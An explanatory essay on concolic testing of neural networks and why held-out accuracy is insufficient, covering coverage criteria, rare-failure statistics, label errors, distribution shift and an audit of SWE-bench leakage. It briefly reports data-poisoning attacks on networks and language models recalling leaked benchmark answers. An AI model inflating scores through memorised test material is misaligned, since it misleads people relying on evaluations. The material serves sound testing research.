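# Concolic testing of neural networks, and why test accuracy is not enough

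## Background: neural networks, test sets and test criteria

Concolic testing is a method of generating test inputs for software. A tool runs a program on a concrete input and records, as equations and inequalities, the conditions that determined the run's path. It then reverses one of those conditions and solves for a new input that sends the program down a different path. Software engineers developed the method for ordinary programs in the mid-2000s, and a group at Oxford and Liverpool adapted it to neural networks in 2018.

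Developers usually accept a neural network based on its accuracy, the share of right answers it gives on labelled data that they kept out of training. This practice comes from machine learning, where the main terms are training set, test set and accuracy, while concolic testing comes from software engineering, which uses test suite, oracle and coverage. Judging whether someone has tested a network properly requires knowing both sets of terms, because "test" means rather different things in the two fields.

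### Feedforward networks

The networks in question are mostly classifiers: a list of numbers goes in (one per pixel, for a greyscale image) and a label comes out. In a feedforward network the numbers travel in one direction, from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron holds a single number. To compute it, a neuron takes the values v₁, v₂, … of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight that training has fixed, and adds up the products together with one more constant, the bias b:

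u = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ + b

A hidden neuron then passes u through an activation function. The most common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The neuron is "on" when u is positive and "off" when u is negative, in which case it contributes nothing to the next layer. Output neurons skip this step, and the network picks the label whose output neuron has the largest value. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) build the method in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* on this definition.

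A small example network takes two inputs, the brightness of the top half of a picture and that of the bottom half. One hidden neuron computes top minus bottom, the other computes bottom minus top, and all biases are zero. Each hidden neuron feeds its own output, "top" or "bottom", with a weight of 1. For inputs of 0.8 and 0.3, the top-minus-bottom neuron computes 0.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the bottom-minus-top neuron computes −0.5, which ReLU changes to 0. The outputs are 0.5 and 0, so the label is "top".

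ReLU makes a network a collection of linear formulas, whereas any stack of layers without it would reduce to a single one. An input's activation pattern records which hidden neurons are on and which are off. For a fixed pattern, the network's computation involves only multiplication by constants and addition. Sun and colleagues treat activation patterns as the counterpart of paths through a program, and most of the technical work on concolic testing of networks relies on that parallel.

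Real networks are much larger. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested fifteen of them, from a digit recogniser with 52 neurons to an image classifier with 94,059.

### The test set and held-out accuracy

Developers train a neural network by collecting correctly labelled examples and running an algorithm that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's error on those examples. Pei and colleagues point out that developers therefore influence the network's rules only indirectly, by changing the data or the architecture, and mostly do not know what the rules are. A tester cannot look in the source code to find out why the network classified a picture as a 4.

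A network can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold some examples back. They usually split a labelled dataset at random into a training set and a test set. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on the test set, which comes from the same source as the training data. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. LeNet-5, a small and old design, reached 98.96% on MNIST when Pei and colleagues trained it, or 104 wrong answers in 10,000. The 52-neuron LeNet-1 reached 98.33%, or 167 wrong.

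Held-out accuracy in the sense above requires test data from the same source as the training data. Pei and colleagues also trained detectors of malicious PDF files on one collection, then tested them on malicious files from VirusTotal and harmless files they had crawled from Google. The detectors scored a little over 96%. That figure is useful, but it is not held-out accuracy, because the test files came from different sources than the training files.

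### Test suites, oracles and coverage

A test suite is the set of inputs on which software testers run a system. The 10,000 MNIST test images are a test suite in this sense. Testers also need an oracle, which is whatever decides whether each output is right.

Ordinary programs often have a crude built-in oracle, because a crash, a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code) or a run that never ends is a fault whatever the right answer was. A network that misreads a digit still returns a label in the normal way, so the right label has to come from outside the network. For held-out data, people supply the labels, which is expensive and, in some fields, barely possible at scale. Pei and colleagues give the example of executable files, where even a security professional has trouble telling a malicious file from a harmless one without running it.

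Any test suite is a tiny sample of the possible inputs, so testers also ask how much of the system it exercises. A coverage criterion is a rule that generates a list of things a suite must exercise. Each item is a coverage requirement, and the suite's coverage is the share of requirements it meets.

Statement coverage, the simplest such rule, requires the tests to run every statement in the program, because a test suite cannot reveal a fault in a line it never runs. A suite with full statement coverage can still miss many faults. For example, a line that divides by y works when y is 5 but crashes when y is 0, so a test with y = 5 covers the line without revealing the fault.

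Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter, and avionics developers use it for the software whose failure would be most dangerous. A decision is a whole yes-or-no expression in the code, and conditions are its elementary parts. The test suite must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. For example, an invented rule might allow a jet engine's thrust reverser to open if the wheels are on the ground and either the pilot has pulled the lever or a mechanic has set a service switch. Four tests are enough to show this for all three conditions in the rule.

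| Test | Wheels on ground | Lever pulled | Switch set | Reverser opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the wheels, tests 1 and 3 only in the lever, and tests 3 and 4 only in the switch. The decision changes within each pair. Tests 1 and 2, one for each outcome, would be enough for statement coverage, but they would miss the mistake if the programmer had forgotten the switch. Test 4 catches it. Testing every combination would take eight tests here, and the number doubles with each added condition, while MC/DC usually needs only one more test than there are conditions.

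### Line coverage of a network's code

Measuring how many lines of a network's code the test set runs is useless, because all inputs run the same few lines of arithmetic, while the network's behaviour depends on its weights. The program for the two-input network above multiplies, adds, applies ReLU and picks the largest output, and the input 0.8 and 0.3 runs every line of it. Yet the bottom-minus-top neuron stayed off, so this test would not reveal a bad weight in that neuron, even though such a weight could ruin the answer for every picture with a bright bottom half.

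Pei and colleagues checked this on their fifteen networks. Ten randomly chosen test inputs ran 100% of the lines of Python code for every network, and for most networks a single input was enough. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, counting a neuron as covered only if its rescaled output exceeded 0.75. The same ten inputs never covered more than 34% of a network's neurons, and they covered only 0.3% in the 94,059-neuron classifier. A lower threshold would have given higher neuron coverage, but the line coverage result doesn't depend on a threshold. The experiment is therefore good evidence that line coverage is uninformative for networks, and much weaker evidence that neuron coverage is the right replacement.

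### Symbolic and concolic execution of a small program

Once testers have a list of requirements, they need inputs that meet them. Here is a program with one branch, which doubles a number and fails if the result is 12:

```
y = read_integer()
z = 2 * y
if z == 12:
    fail()
else:
    print("OK")
```

Random testing is impractical here because the program prints "OK" for practically all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible 32-bit integer inputs. *DART*, a 2005 paper by Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen on automatic testing of C programs, makes the same point with the test "x==10", which a random 32-bit input has a 1 in 2³² chance of passing.

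Symbolic execution runs the program on a variable, here written λ, instead of a value. After the second line, z is 2λ. At the branch, λ could still be anything, so the tool splits the run in two. One copy continues under the condition 2λ = 12 and the other under 2λ ≠ 12. The conditions collected along a run form its path constraint. At the end of each path, the tool passes the path constraint to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. The solver returns an input that takes exactly that path.

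Concolic execution starts from an actual run. Suppose the first input is 5. The program computes 10, takes the "else" branch and prints "OK". Alongside, the tool tracks the same run in terms of λ and records the condition that held at the branch, 2λ ≠ 12. It negates that condition, which gives 2λ = 12, and the solver returns λ = 6. The program runs again, on 6, and fails. Two runs have covered both branches and every statement. (If 32-bit integers wrap round on overflow, there is a second solution, −2,147,483,642, which few human testers would have thought to try.)

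With more branches, the loop continues. Each run produces a path constraint. The tool keeps the conditions before some branch, negates the condition at that branch and solves again. The *DART* paper includes the example of a toy air-conditioner controller that violates an assertion only if it receives the message 3 and then the message 0. A random pair of 32-bit messages has one chance in 2⁶⁴ of being that pair, and random search found nothing in hours. The concolic search found the violation on its seventh run, in less than a second.

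### Why mix the two kinds of run

Symbolic execution on its own looks more thorough because it follows both sides of every branch, but the number of paths usually grows exponentially with the number of branches in the code. *Symbolic Execution for Software Testing*, a 2013 overview by Cadar and Sen, describes this problem, which testers call path explosion. Twenty independent branches make more than a million paths, and a loop whose length depends on the input can make infinitely many. *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, a survey from 2025, still lists path explosion among the method's main limitations.

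This problem is extreme in neural networks. Fifty hidden ReLU neurons, each on or off, allow up to 2⁵⁰ activation patterns, or about 10¹⁵. The weights rule out many of these, but too many remain to enumerate. Sun and colleagues give this as their reason for using concolic testing, in which a concrete run picks out one pattern and the symbolic analysis considers only that pattern and small departures from it.

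The concrete run gives a concolic tool a starting point and lets it use a limited budget one path at a time, but combining concrete and symbolic runs does not solve path explosion. A tool that aims to cover every path must still explore all of them. Sen called path explosion a primary challenge in scaling concolic testing in *DART*, a later conference talk that reuses the title of the 2005 paper.

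Godefroid and colleagues had two other reasons for mixing concrete and symbolic execution. The first was that solvers cannot handle some conditions. Cadar and Sen illustrate this with a program that compares an input x with the remainder of y² on division by 50. A solver that handles only linear formulas cannot solve that condition. But if the concrete run had y = 7, the tool can substitute the actual remainder, 49, and solve x = 49 instead. This keeps y fixed at 7, so the tool can no longer reach some paths. The second reason was false alarms. Tools that only analyse source code report many "faults" that can never happen, whereas a concolic tool reports failures that occurred when it ran the program.

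That last run matters because a solved input can take a different path from the predicted one, for instance when the symbolic model handles floating-point arithmetic imprecisely. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem and cites a report of such divergences at rates above 60%. It also stresses that concolic testing misses paths, so a search that ends without finding a failure does not ordinarily prove that none exists. *DART* is an exception if its search finishes without ever falling back on a concrete value, because it has then covered every feasible path.

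### From C programs to networks

Symbolic execution dates from the mid-1970s. Sen, Marinov and Agha (2005), in *CUTE*, credit Eric Larson and Todd Austin with first combining it with concrete runs, to look for faults along the path that a given input takes. *DART* then used the combination to generate new inputs one after another. It found ways to crash 65% of about 600 functions in oSIP, an open-source library for internet telephony, though most of the crashes came from the same careless handling of null pointers and it was unclear how serious they were. *CUTE*, published later the same year, extended the approach to programs with pointers and linked data structures and introduced the term "concolic". Microsoft adopted such tools on a large scale. According to Baldoni and colleagues, they have run around the clock since 2008 and found nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing (feeding a program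 altered files) turned up during the development of Windows 7. In 2017, *DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage for testing neural networks and generated inputs by following gradients, without a solver. A year later, Sun and colleagues published DeepConcolic, by their account the first concolic tester for neural networks.

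## What a held-out accuracy figure does and does not show

### What the figure estimates

For any given use, a classifier has a true accuracy: the chance that it labels the next input correctly. Developers estimate this chance from a sample of test inputs. The estimate is unbiased if the test inputs are drawn at random from the inputs in use, their labels are correct and the network did not train on them, meaning that the average over many such test sets would equal the true accuracy. If every error also does about the same harm, the estimate gives users most of what they need to know. It requires no knowledge of the network's internals and can be used to compare networks with different designs. Coverage figures cannot replace it because they do not measure how often a network fails.

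Software testers have objected to relying on so many conditions. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) propose several coverage criteria for networks. They accept that accuracy can indicate quality but call it "far from complete, and oftentimes unreliable". They complain that accuracy doesn't measure what the neurons are doing, that it depends heavily on how representative the test data are, and that a network can score well and still fail under attack.

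The point about representative data is sound, and statisticians would agree with it. The complaint about neurons is weaker as it stands. Wrong outputs cause the harm, so examining neurons is worthwhile only if it helps to find or predict wrong outputs, and only experiments can show whether it does. The case against relying on accuracy alone consists of several separate claims, each with its own remedy, and most of the remedies don't involve neurons.

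### Sampling error and rare failures

Suppose a network labels 9,900 of 10,000 test images correctly. Another random 10,000 would have given a slightly different count. For a measured accuracy a on n independent tests, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(a(1 − a)/n) = √(0.99 × 0.01/10,000) ≈ 0.001

or a tenth of a percentage point. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, from 98.8% to 99.2%. This is precise enough for most purposes. The two digit recognisers that Pei and colleagues trained, at 98.96% and 98.33%, have intervals that do not even overlap, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap between them.

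The formula assumes independent tests, but frames from the same video clip are not independent, because a network that misclassifies one frame will probably misclassify the next. Suppose a test set has ten thousand frames from a hundred short clips. In the extreme case, where the network classifies either all or none of a clip's frames correctly, the effective sample size is 100 and the interval is ten times as wide.

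Rare failures are much harder to measure. Suppose a tester runs n independent tests and sees no failure at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Ten thousand tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million.

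Aircraft software engineers faced this problem long before anyone wanted to certify a neural network. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose probability of failure over ten hours must be at most 10⁻⁹. At ten inputs a second, the system handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so its failure rate per input must stay below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, one copy running in real time would take more than a million years to fail once, on average, and ten thousand copies running in parallel would take 114 years.

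Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. They consider an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate and sees the software run for a time t₀ without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is therefore one half.

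They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that gaining confidence in the repaired program by testing requires running it for a long time again. I expect this warning to apply more strongly to networks, since retraining on failures can change every weight.

The best reply is that few uses need such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini themselves give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable machine would often lower the risk. Systems that receive inputs infrequently are also easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, it takes about 1.3 years of testing to show that the system meets the same 10⁻⁹ requirement. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification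 is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that simulation has made very long tests feasible, so the doubt is now whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. They add that they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

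The 3/n rule bounds the failure rate in use only if the test inputs are drawn at random from real use. Coverage tools generate inputs to activate particular neurons, so even three million passes on those inputs would not bound that rate.

### Averages over unequal groups

Overall accuracy is an average weighted by how often each kind of input occurs in the test set. A road-scene classifier that does well by day and badly at night can therefore have a high overall accuracy if the test set contains few night scenes.

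| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,800 | 9,780 | 99.8% | 70% |
| Night | 200 | 120 | 60% | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99.0% | 100% |

Accuracy on the test set is 99.0%, but night scenes make up only 2% of the set and account for 80 of its 100 errors. In real use, 30% of scenes are at night, so accuracy is 0.7 × 99.8% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 87.9%. The error rate is then about twelve times the test error rate, although the network is no worse at either kind of scene. A larger test set with the same 2% of night scenes would still estimate accuracy on the wrong mix of scenes, only more precisely.

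This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it receives in use. Reliability engineers know the problem from ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability can be defined only for a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

Testers can fix this by reporting accuracy for each group and reweighting the groups to match the expected use. They only need to record which images show night scenes and estimate how common such scenes will be. Since this fix still uses accuracy as the measure, the example is a reason not to report a single average, but it gives little support for coverage criteria.

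Reweighting has limits. The night figure comes from only 200 images, so its 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%, which alone makes the reweighted figure uncertain by two percentage points either way. Finer groups increase the uncertainty. Ten yes-or-no attributes (night, rain, tunnel and so on) define 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 images would leave fewer than ten for each, on average. Somebody also has to think of each group in advance. Finally, the calculation assumes that the network handles night scenes in use as well as those in the test set. Measured drops in accuracy on newly collected data give reason to doubt this.

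### Errors of unequal cost

Accuracy weights all errors equally. Two hypothetical pedestrian detectors each make 100 errors on the same 10,000 images, so both score 99%. Detector A misses 10 pedestrians and raises 90 false alarms, while detector B misses 90 and raises 10. If a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, A's weighted error total is 1,090 and B's is 9,010. If only 1% of the images contained a pedestrian, a program that always answered "no pedestrian" would also score 99%.

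Timing can matter as much as the type of error. Littlewood and Strigini observe that safety-related failures of flight-control software are most likely at take-off and landing, so a failure rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. They suggest that in air traffic control, a few long outages are probably less dangerous than many short ones, or than certain kinds of incorrect output.

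Testers can again correct much of the problem using the existing test results. They can count misses and false alarms separately, multiply each count by a weight for how harmful that error is, and compare the totals. Someone has to choose the weights, however, because no dataset shows how many needless emergency stops are as bad as one collision. Sampling error is also a problem again, because the most harmful errors are often rare. Detector A's 10 misses are compatible with a long-run average of about 5 to 18 per 10,000 images, so its true weighted total could be roughly half the estimate or nearly twice as much.

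### Wrong labels

So far we have assumed that the test labels are right. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked this for ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They looked for examples where a model that had not trained on the example gave a high probability to a different label. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then reviewed each of these examples, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

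By this count, an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, 5.8% for the validation set of ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories) and 10.1% for QuickDraw (a collection of sketches). The MNIST rate is just 15 images in 10,000, but the better of Pei and colleagues' digit recognisers made only 104 errors, so wrong labels could account for up to one in seven of them.

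The true rates are higher, because the workers saw only the examples that the method had flagged. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures, they rejected the labels of 16%, so Northcutt and colleagues put the total for ImageNet nearer 20%. In most of these extra cases, both the given label and the alternative applied (9.1% of the unflagged pictures). The alternative was clearly better in only 3.2%. A photograph of a desk with a lamp on it has no single right label, and if only one answer counts as correct, accuracy measures agreement with whoever labelled the picture.

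In the same paper, the researchers removed such errors from the full ImageNet validation set, and the ranking of 34 published models stayed largely the same. This is the best reply to the worry about labels. On the mislabelled pictures alone, though, correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first.

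Part of that reversal is inevitable, since a prediction that matches the wrong label cannot also match the corrected one. But it still shows that some of NASNet's lead on these pictures came from reproducing the labellers' mistakes. With corrected labels, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled pictures rose from about 3% to 9%. Developers can probably ignore this effect if their test set was carefully labelled, but those who labelled their own data in a hurry should check a sample of the labels before choosing between models with similar accuracy.

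The experts spent an average of 67 seconds checking each picture, and at least two of them saw each one. At that speed, one person working full time would take about 28 years to check, just once, the three million images needed to show a failure rate of one in a million. For a fast classifier, labeling is therefore likely to limit a statistical test long before computing time does.

### Test data that leaked into training

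A test set also stops being a fair sample once the network has trained on it. A team that collects its own images and splits them once can prevent this fairly easily. Prevention is much harder for language models, which train on text from across the internet, often including the tests that developers later use to assess them.

SWE-bench Verified, a recent case, consists of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the code from before the repair, and it must write a change that passes hidden tests, which serve as the oracle. The score is the share of problems solved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit from February of that year that found faults in both the oracle and the benchmark's separation from training data.

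OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers looked at each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In one case the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Because the audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the reviewers did not check the other 362 for flaws.

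OpenAI looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also gave a hint of leakage in ordinary use, when it solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter from a later release of the software, which the hidden tests required but the description did not clearly ask for.

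Flawed tests lower the score by rejecting good repairs, while leaked answers raise it. If the 82 flawed problems were unsolvable without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. At that level, we cannot tell from the score whether a gain of a few points came from better programming or better recall. OpenAI showed examples of recall but did not estimate how many points it had added, so the audit is stronger evidence that leakage occurred than of how much it raised scores.

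OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that incomplete repairs passed.

A leaked test set was never properly held out, so its failure is not evidence against held-out accuracy itself. Private, freshly written test sets are the right remedy. But a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell whether the developers kept the test data separate. To trust the figure, the reader also needs a reliable record of where the data came from and who had access to them.

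### The worst inputs near a correct one

Even a large, clean and representative test set is a poor way to find a network's worst errors on inputs close to one it classifies correctly. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each pixel either keeps its value or moves to a neighbouring shade of grey, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, versions of the image that a person could not tell apart. A random test set of 10,000 digits will contain practically none of them. The network's output scores change continuously with the input, but the label can change wherever two scores cross, so a correct answer on one image does not guarantee correct answers on its neighbours.

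Networks do misclassify some of those neighbours. An adversarial example is an input that is very close to a correctly classified one and has the same right answer, but that the network classifies differently. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) note in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that the change is sometimes too small for people to see. Attack programs search for such inputs, and concolic testers can also find them.

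A network can score highly on an ordinary test set and still misclassify most adversarial or poisoned inputs. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) report that an MNIST network scored 97.87% on the ordinary test set but 28.37% on adversarial inputs. They used another network for an experiment on data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data. It scored 98.63% on the ordinary test set but 10.38% on poisoned inputs, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

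These low figures are not better estimates of accuracy in use. An attack picks inputs because the network is likely to get them wrong, and a stronger attack would produce a lower figure for the same network. If nobody is choosing inputs to cause errors, adversarial inputs may be so rare that they hardly affect the failure rate, and a random sample counts them in the right proportion. Ordinary software also has faults that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Finding and repairing such a fault would make almost no difference to a single user.

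Rare errors matter if there is an attacker, who needs only one bad input and can search for it. They also matter when a network processes many images. Suppose a network in 100,000 cars processes ten images a second for an hour a day, and one image in ten million triggers a dangerous error. The fleet would produce about 360 such errors every day. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 30 million failure-free random images to rule out a rate that high. A directed search from inputs that the network already gets right may therefore be the only practical way to find the error before it occurs on the road.

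## Testing on data that differ from the test set

Most networks never face an attacker, but the data they receive in use still differ from their test data. Hospitals replace their scanners, researchers move wildlife cameras to another forest, and users phrase questions in ways that no benchmark includes. A shifted test measures how such a change affects accuracy. Testers choose a change, collect or construct a second labelled test set that differs from the first in that way, and compare the same network's accuracy on both sets.

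### Three kinds of change

A data source can change in its inputs, in its group proportions or in the relation between inputs and labels. The table gives an invented example of each for a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays.

| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new scanner produces brighter images | The right diagnosis for each patient |
| Group proportions | An emergency ward sends more pneumonia cases than a screening clinic | How the X-rays of sick and healthy patients look |
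| Relation between input and label | Most patients X-rayed in bed have pneumonia at one hospital, but few do at another | What pneumonia looks like |

Changed group proportions are the easiest to handle, because testers can reweight the accuracy of each group, as with the night scenes above. A changed relation between input and label is harder to detect. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines the important case by splitting an input into core features x_c and spurious features x_s. For a given label y, the core features look the same in training and in testing, while the spurious ones do not:

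p_train(x_c | y) = p_test(x_c | y), but p_train(x_s | y) ≠ p_test(x_s | y)

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows and camels. If the training pictures usually show cows on grass and camels on sand, a network may learn to recognise the grass. Held-out pictures come from the same source, so they also show cows on grass, and the network scores well on them. Training can favour such a network. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) finds that learning a spurious feature can reduce the error on held-out data, because the feature helps predict the label there. The benefit disappears when core and spurious features vary independently.

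Testers should also use the same labelling rule for both datasets in the comparison. If the second hospital's radiologists use a broader definition of pneumonia, the network's outputs will match their labels less often, even though it is no worse at reading X-rays.

A shift can also raise accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a dataset for predicting whether a person has a high income. Women in the dataset are less likely than men to have one, so a classifier that always answered "low income" could score higher on women alone than a working classifier scores on the original mix of men and women. A small drop in accuracy, or even a gain, is therefore weak evidence that a network copes with a shift.

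### New test sets built by the original recipe

The mildest test of this kind uses new data collected in the same way as the original. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. Researchers had competed on both test sets for almost ten years, and many suspected that they had gradually fitted their models to those images.

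For CIFAR-10, the team took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the originals came from, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original dataset. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals, and had Mechanical Turk workers check them using the original instructions. Every model was less accurate on the new images than on the corresponding original test set.

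| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy (95% interval) | Drop in points | Error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% (94.5–96.4) | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, cudaconvnet | 88.5% | 77.5% (75.7–79.3) | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% (71.3–73.1) | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% (43.0–45.0) | 12.5 | 1.3 |

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. Sampling error was too small, since 10,000 images give a confidence interval of at most one percentage point either way. Each point gained on the original test went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, whereas years of tuning on the old test set would have made later models gain less on the new images than on the old ones. That left a difference between the old and new images as the most likely explanation, although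 the researchers could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

The steeper gains do not clearly show that better models are more robust. The best CIFAR-10 model lost the fewest percentage points of accuracy, but its error rate nearly tripled, while the much older cudaconvnet's error rate doubled. Anyone reporting a gap should give the accuracy on both test sets, so that readers can calculate both the drop in accuracy and the relative increase in error.

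The ImageNet drop depended heavily on how the team chose among correctly labelled pictures. Workers saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given object, such as a throne. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on images that matched the originals in measured selection frequency. It fell by 3.2 points when the team required a frequency of at least 0.7, and rose by 2.1 points when they used the ten most frequently selected images in each category. The three results span about 14 points, roughly the accuracy range of all the convolutional networks in the study that came after AlexNet.

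Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found an error in the matched version. Only about ten workers judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. Suppose eight of ten workers select a picture. If it comes from the unfiltered Flickr pool, where mediocre pictures are common, it is quite likely a mediocre one that scored high by chance. An original ImageNet picture with the same score has already passed one quality check, so its true frequency is probably higher. Matching pictures by score therefore puts harder ones into the new set.

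In a simplified model of this process, a share c/(n + c) of the new test set resembles the unfiltered pool, where n is the number of workers per image and c depends on the spread of frequencies. If c = 4, which Engstrom and colleagues use as an illustration, the share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

They then had forty workers judge each image. The original pictures averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Adjusting for the new measurements reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the slight noise in the forty-worker figures lowered the best estimate of the unexplained drop to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

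About eight of the twelve points therefore came from pictures that people also found harder to match to their labels. The networks did misclassify those pictures, so the measured accuracy on the new set stands, but they would lose much less accuracy on new pictures as hard as the original ones. The correction does not apply to CIFAR-10, where nobody matched images by selection frequency. Recht and colleagues separately found that people did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for the networks as on the original ones.

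### Corrupted images and data from the field

Another way to build a shifted test is to alter the existing images. The labels stay valid, because a foggy picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 75 computer-generated corruptions to ImageNet pictures. They found that networks improved a great deal on clean pictures between AlexNet and the later ResNet designs, but that relative corruption robustness, which measures how much a corruption adds to a network's errors, barely changed.

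*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of such benchmarks, quotes the objection that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications. The benchmark assumes that a network has no prior information about the corruption, even if the same corruption recurs. For example, a camera with a scratched lens produces the same scratch in every frame, and a system could adapt to it.

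Performance on artificial corruptions also does not reliably predict performance under natural changes. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten real-world datasets, to test such changes. In one dataset, the training images are satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and the test images are from 2016 to 2018. In another, the test images are photographs of animals from cameras that supplied no training data. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that large performance gaps remain under natural shifts even for methods that do very well on synthetic ones.

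In medicine, the obvious way to test a network on different data is to use data from another hospital. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. It measured performance as AUC, the chance that the neural network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

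A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data together reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out patients from those two sources, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Yet it did no worse in Indiana than on either source separately, where its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 for NIH patients. The pooled figure was misleadingly high because 34.2% of the X-rays at Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

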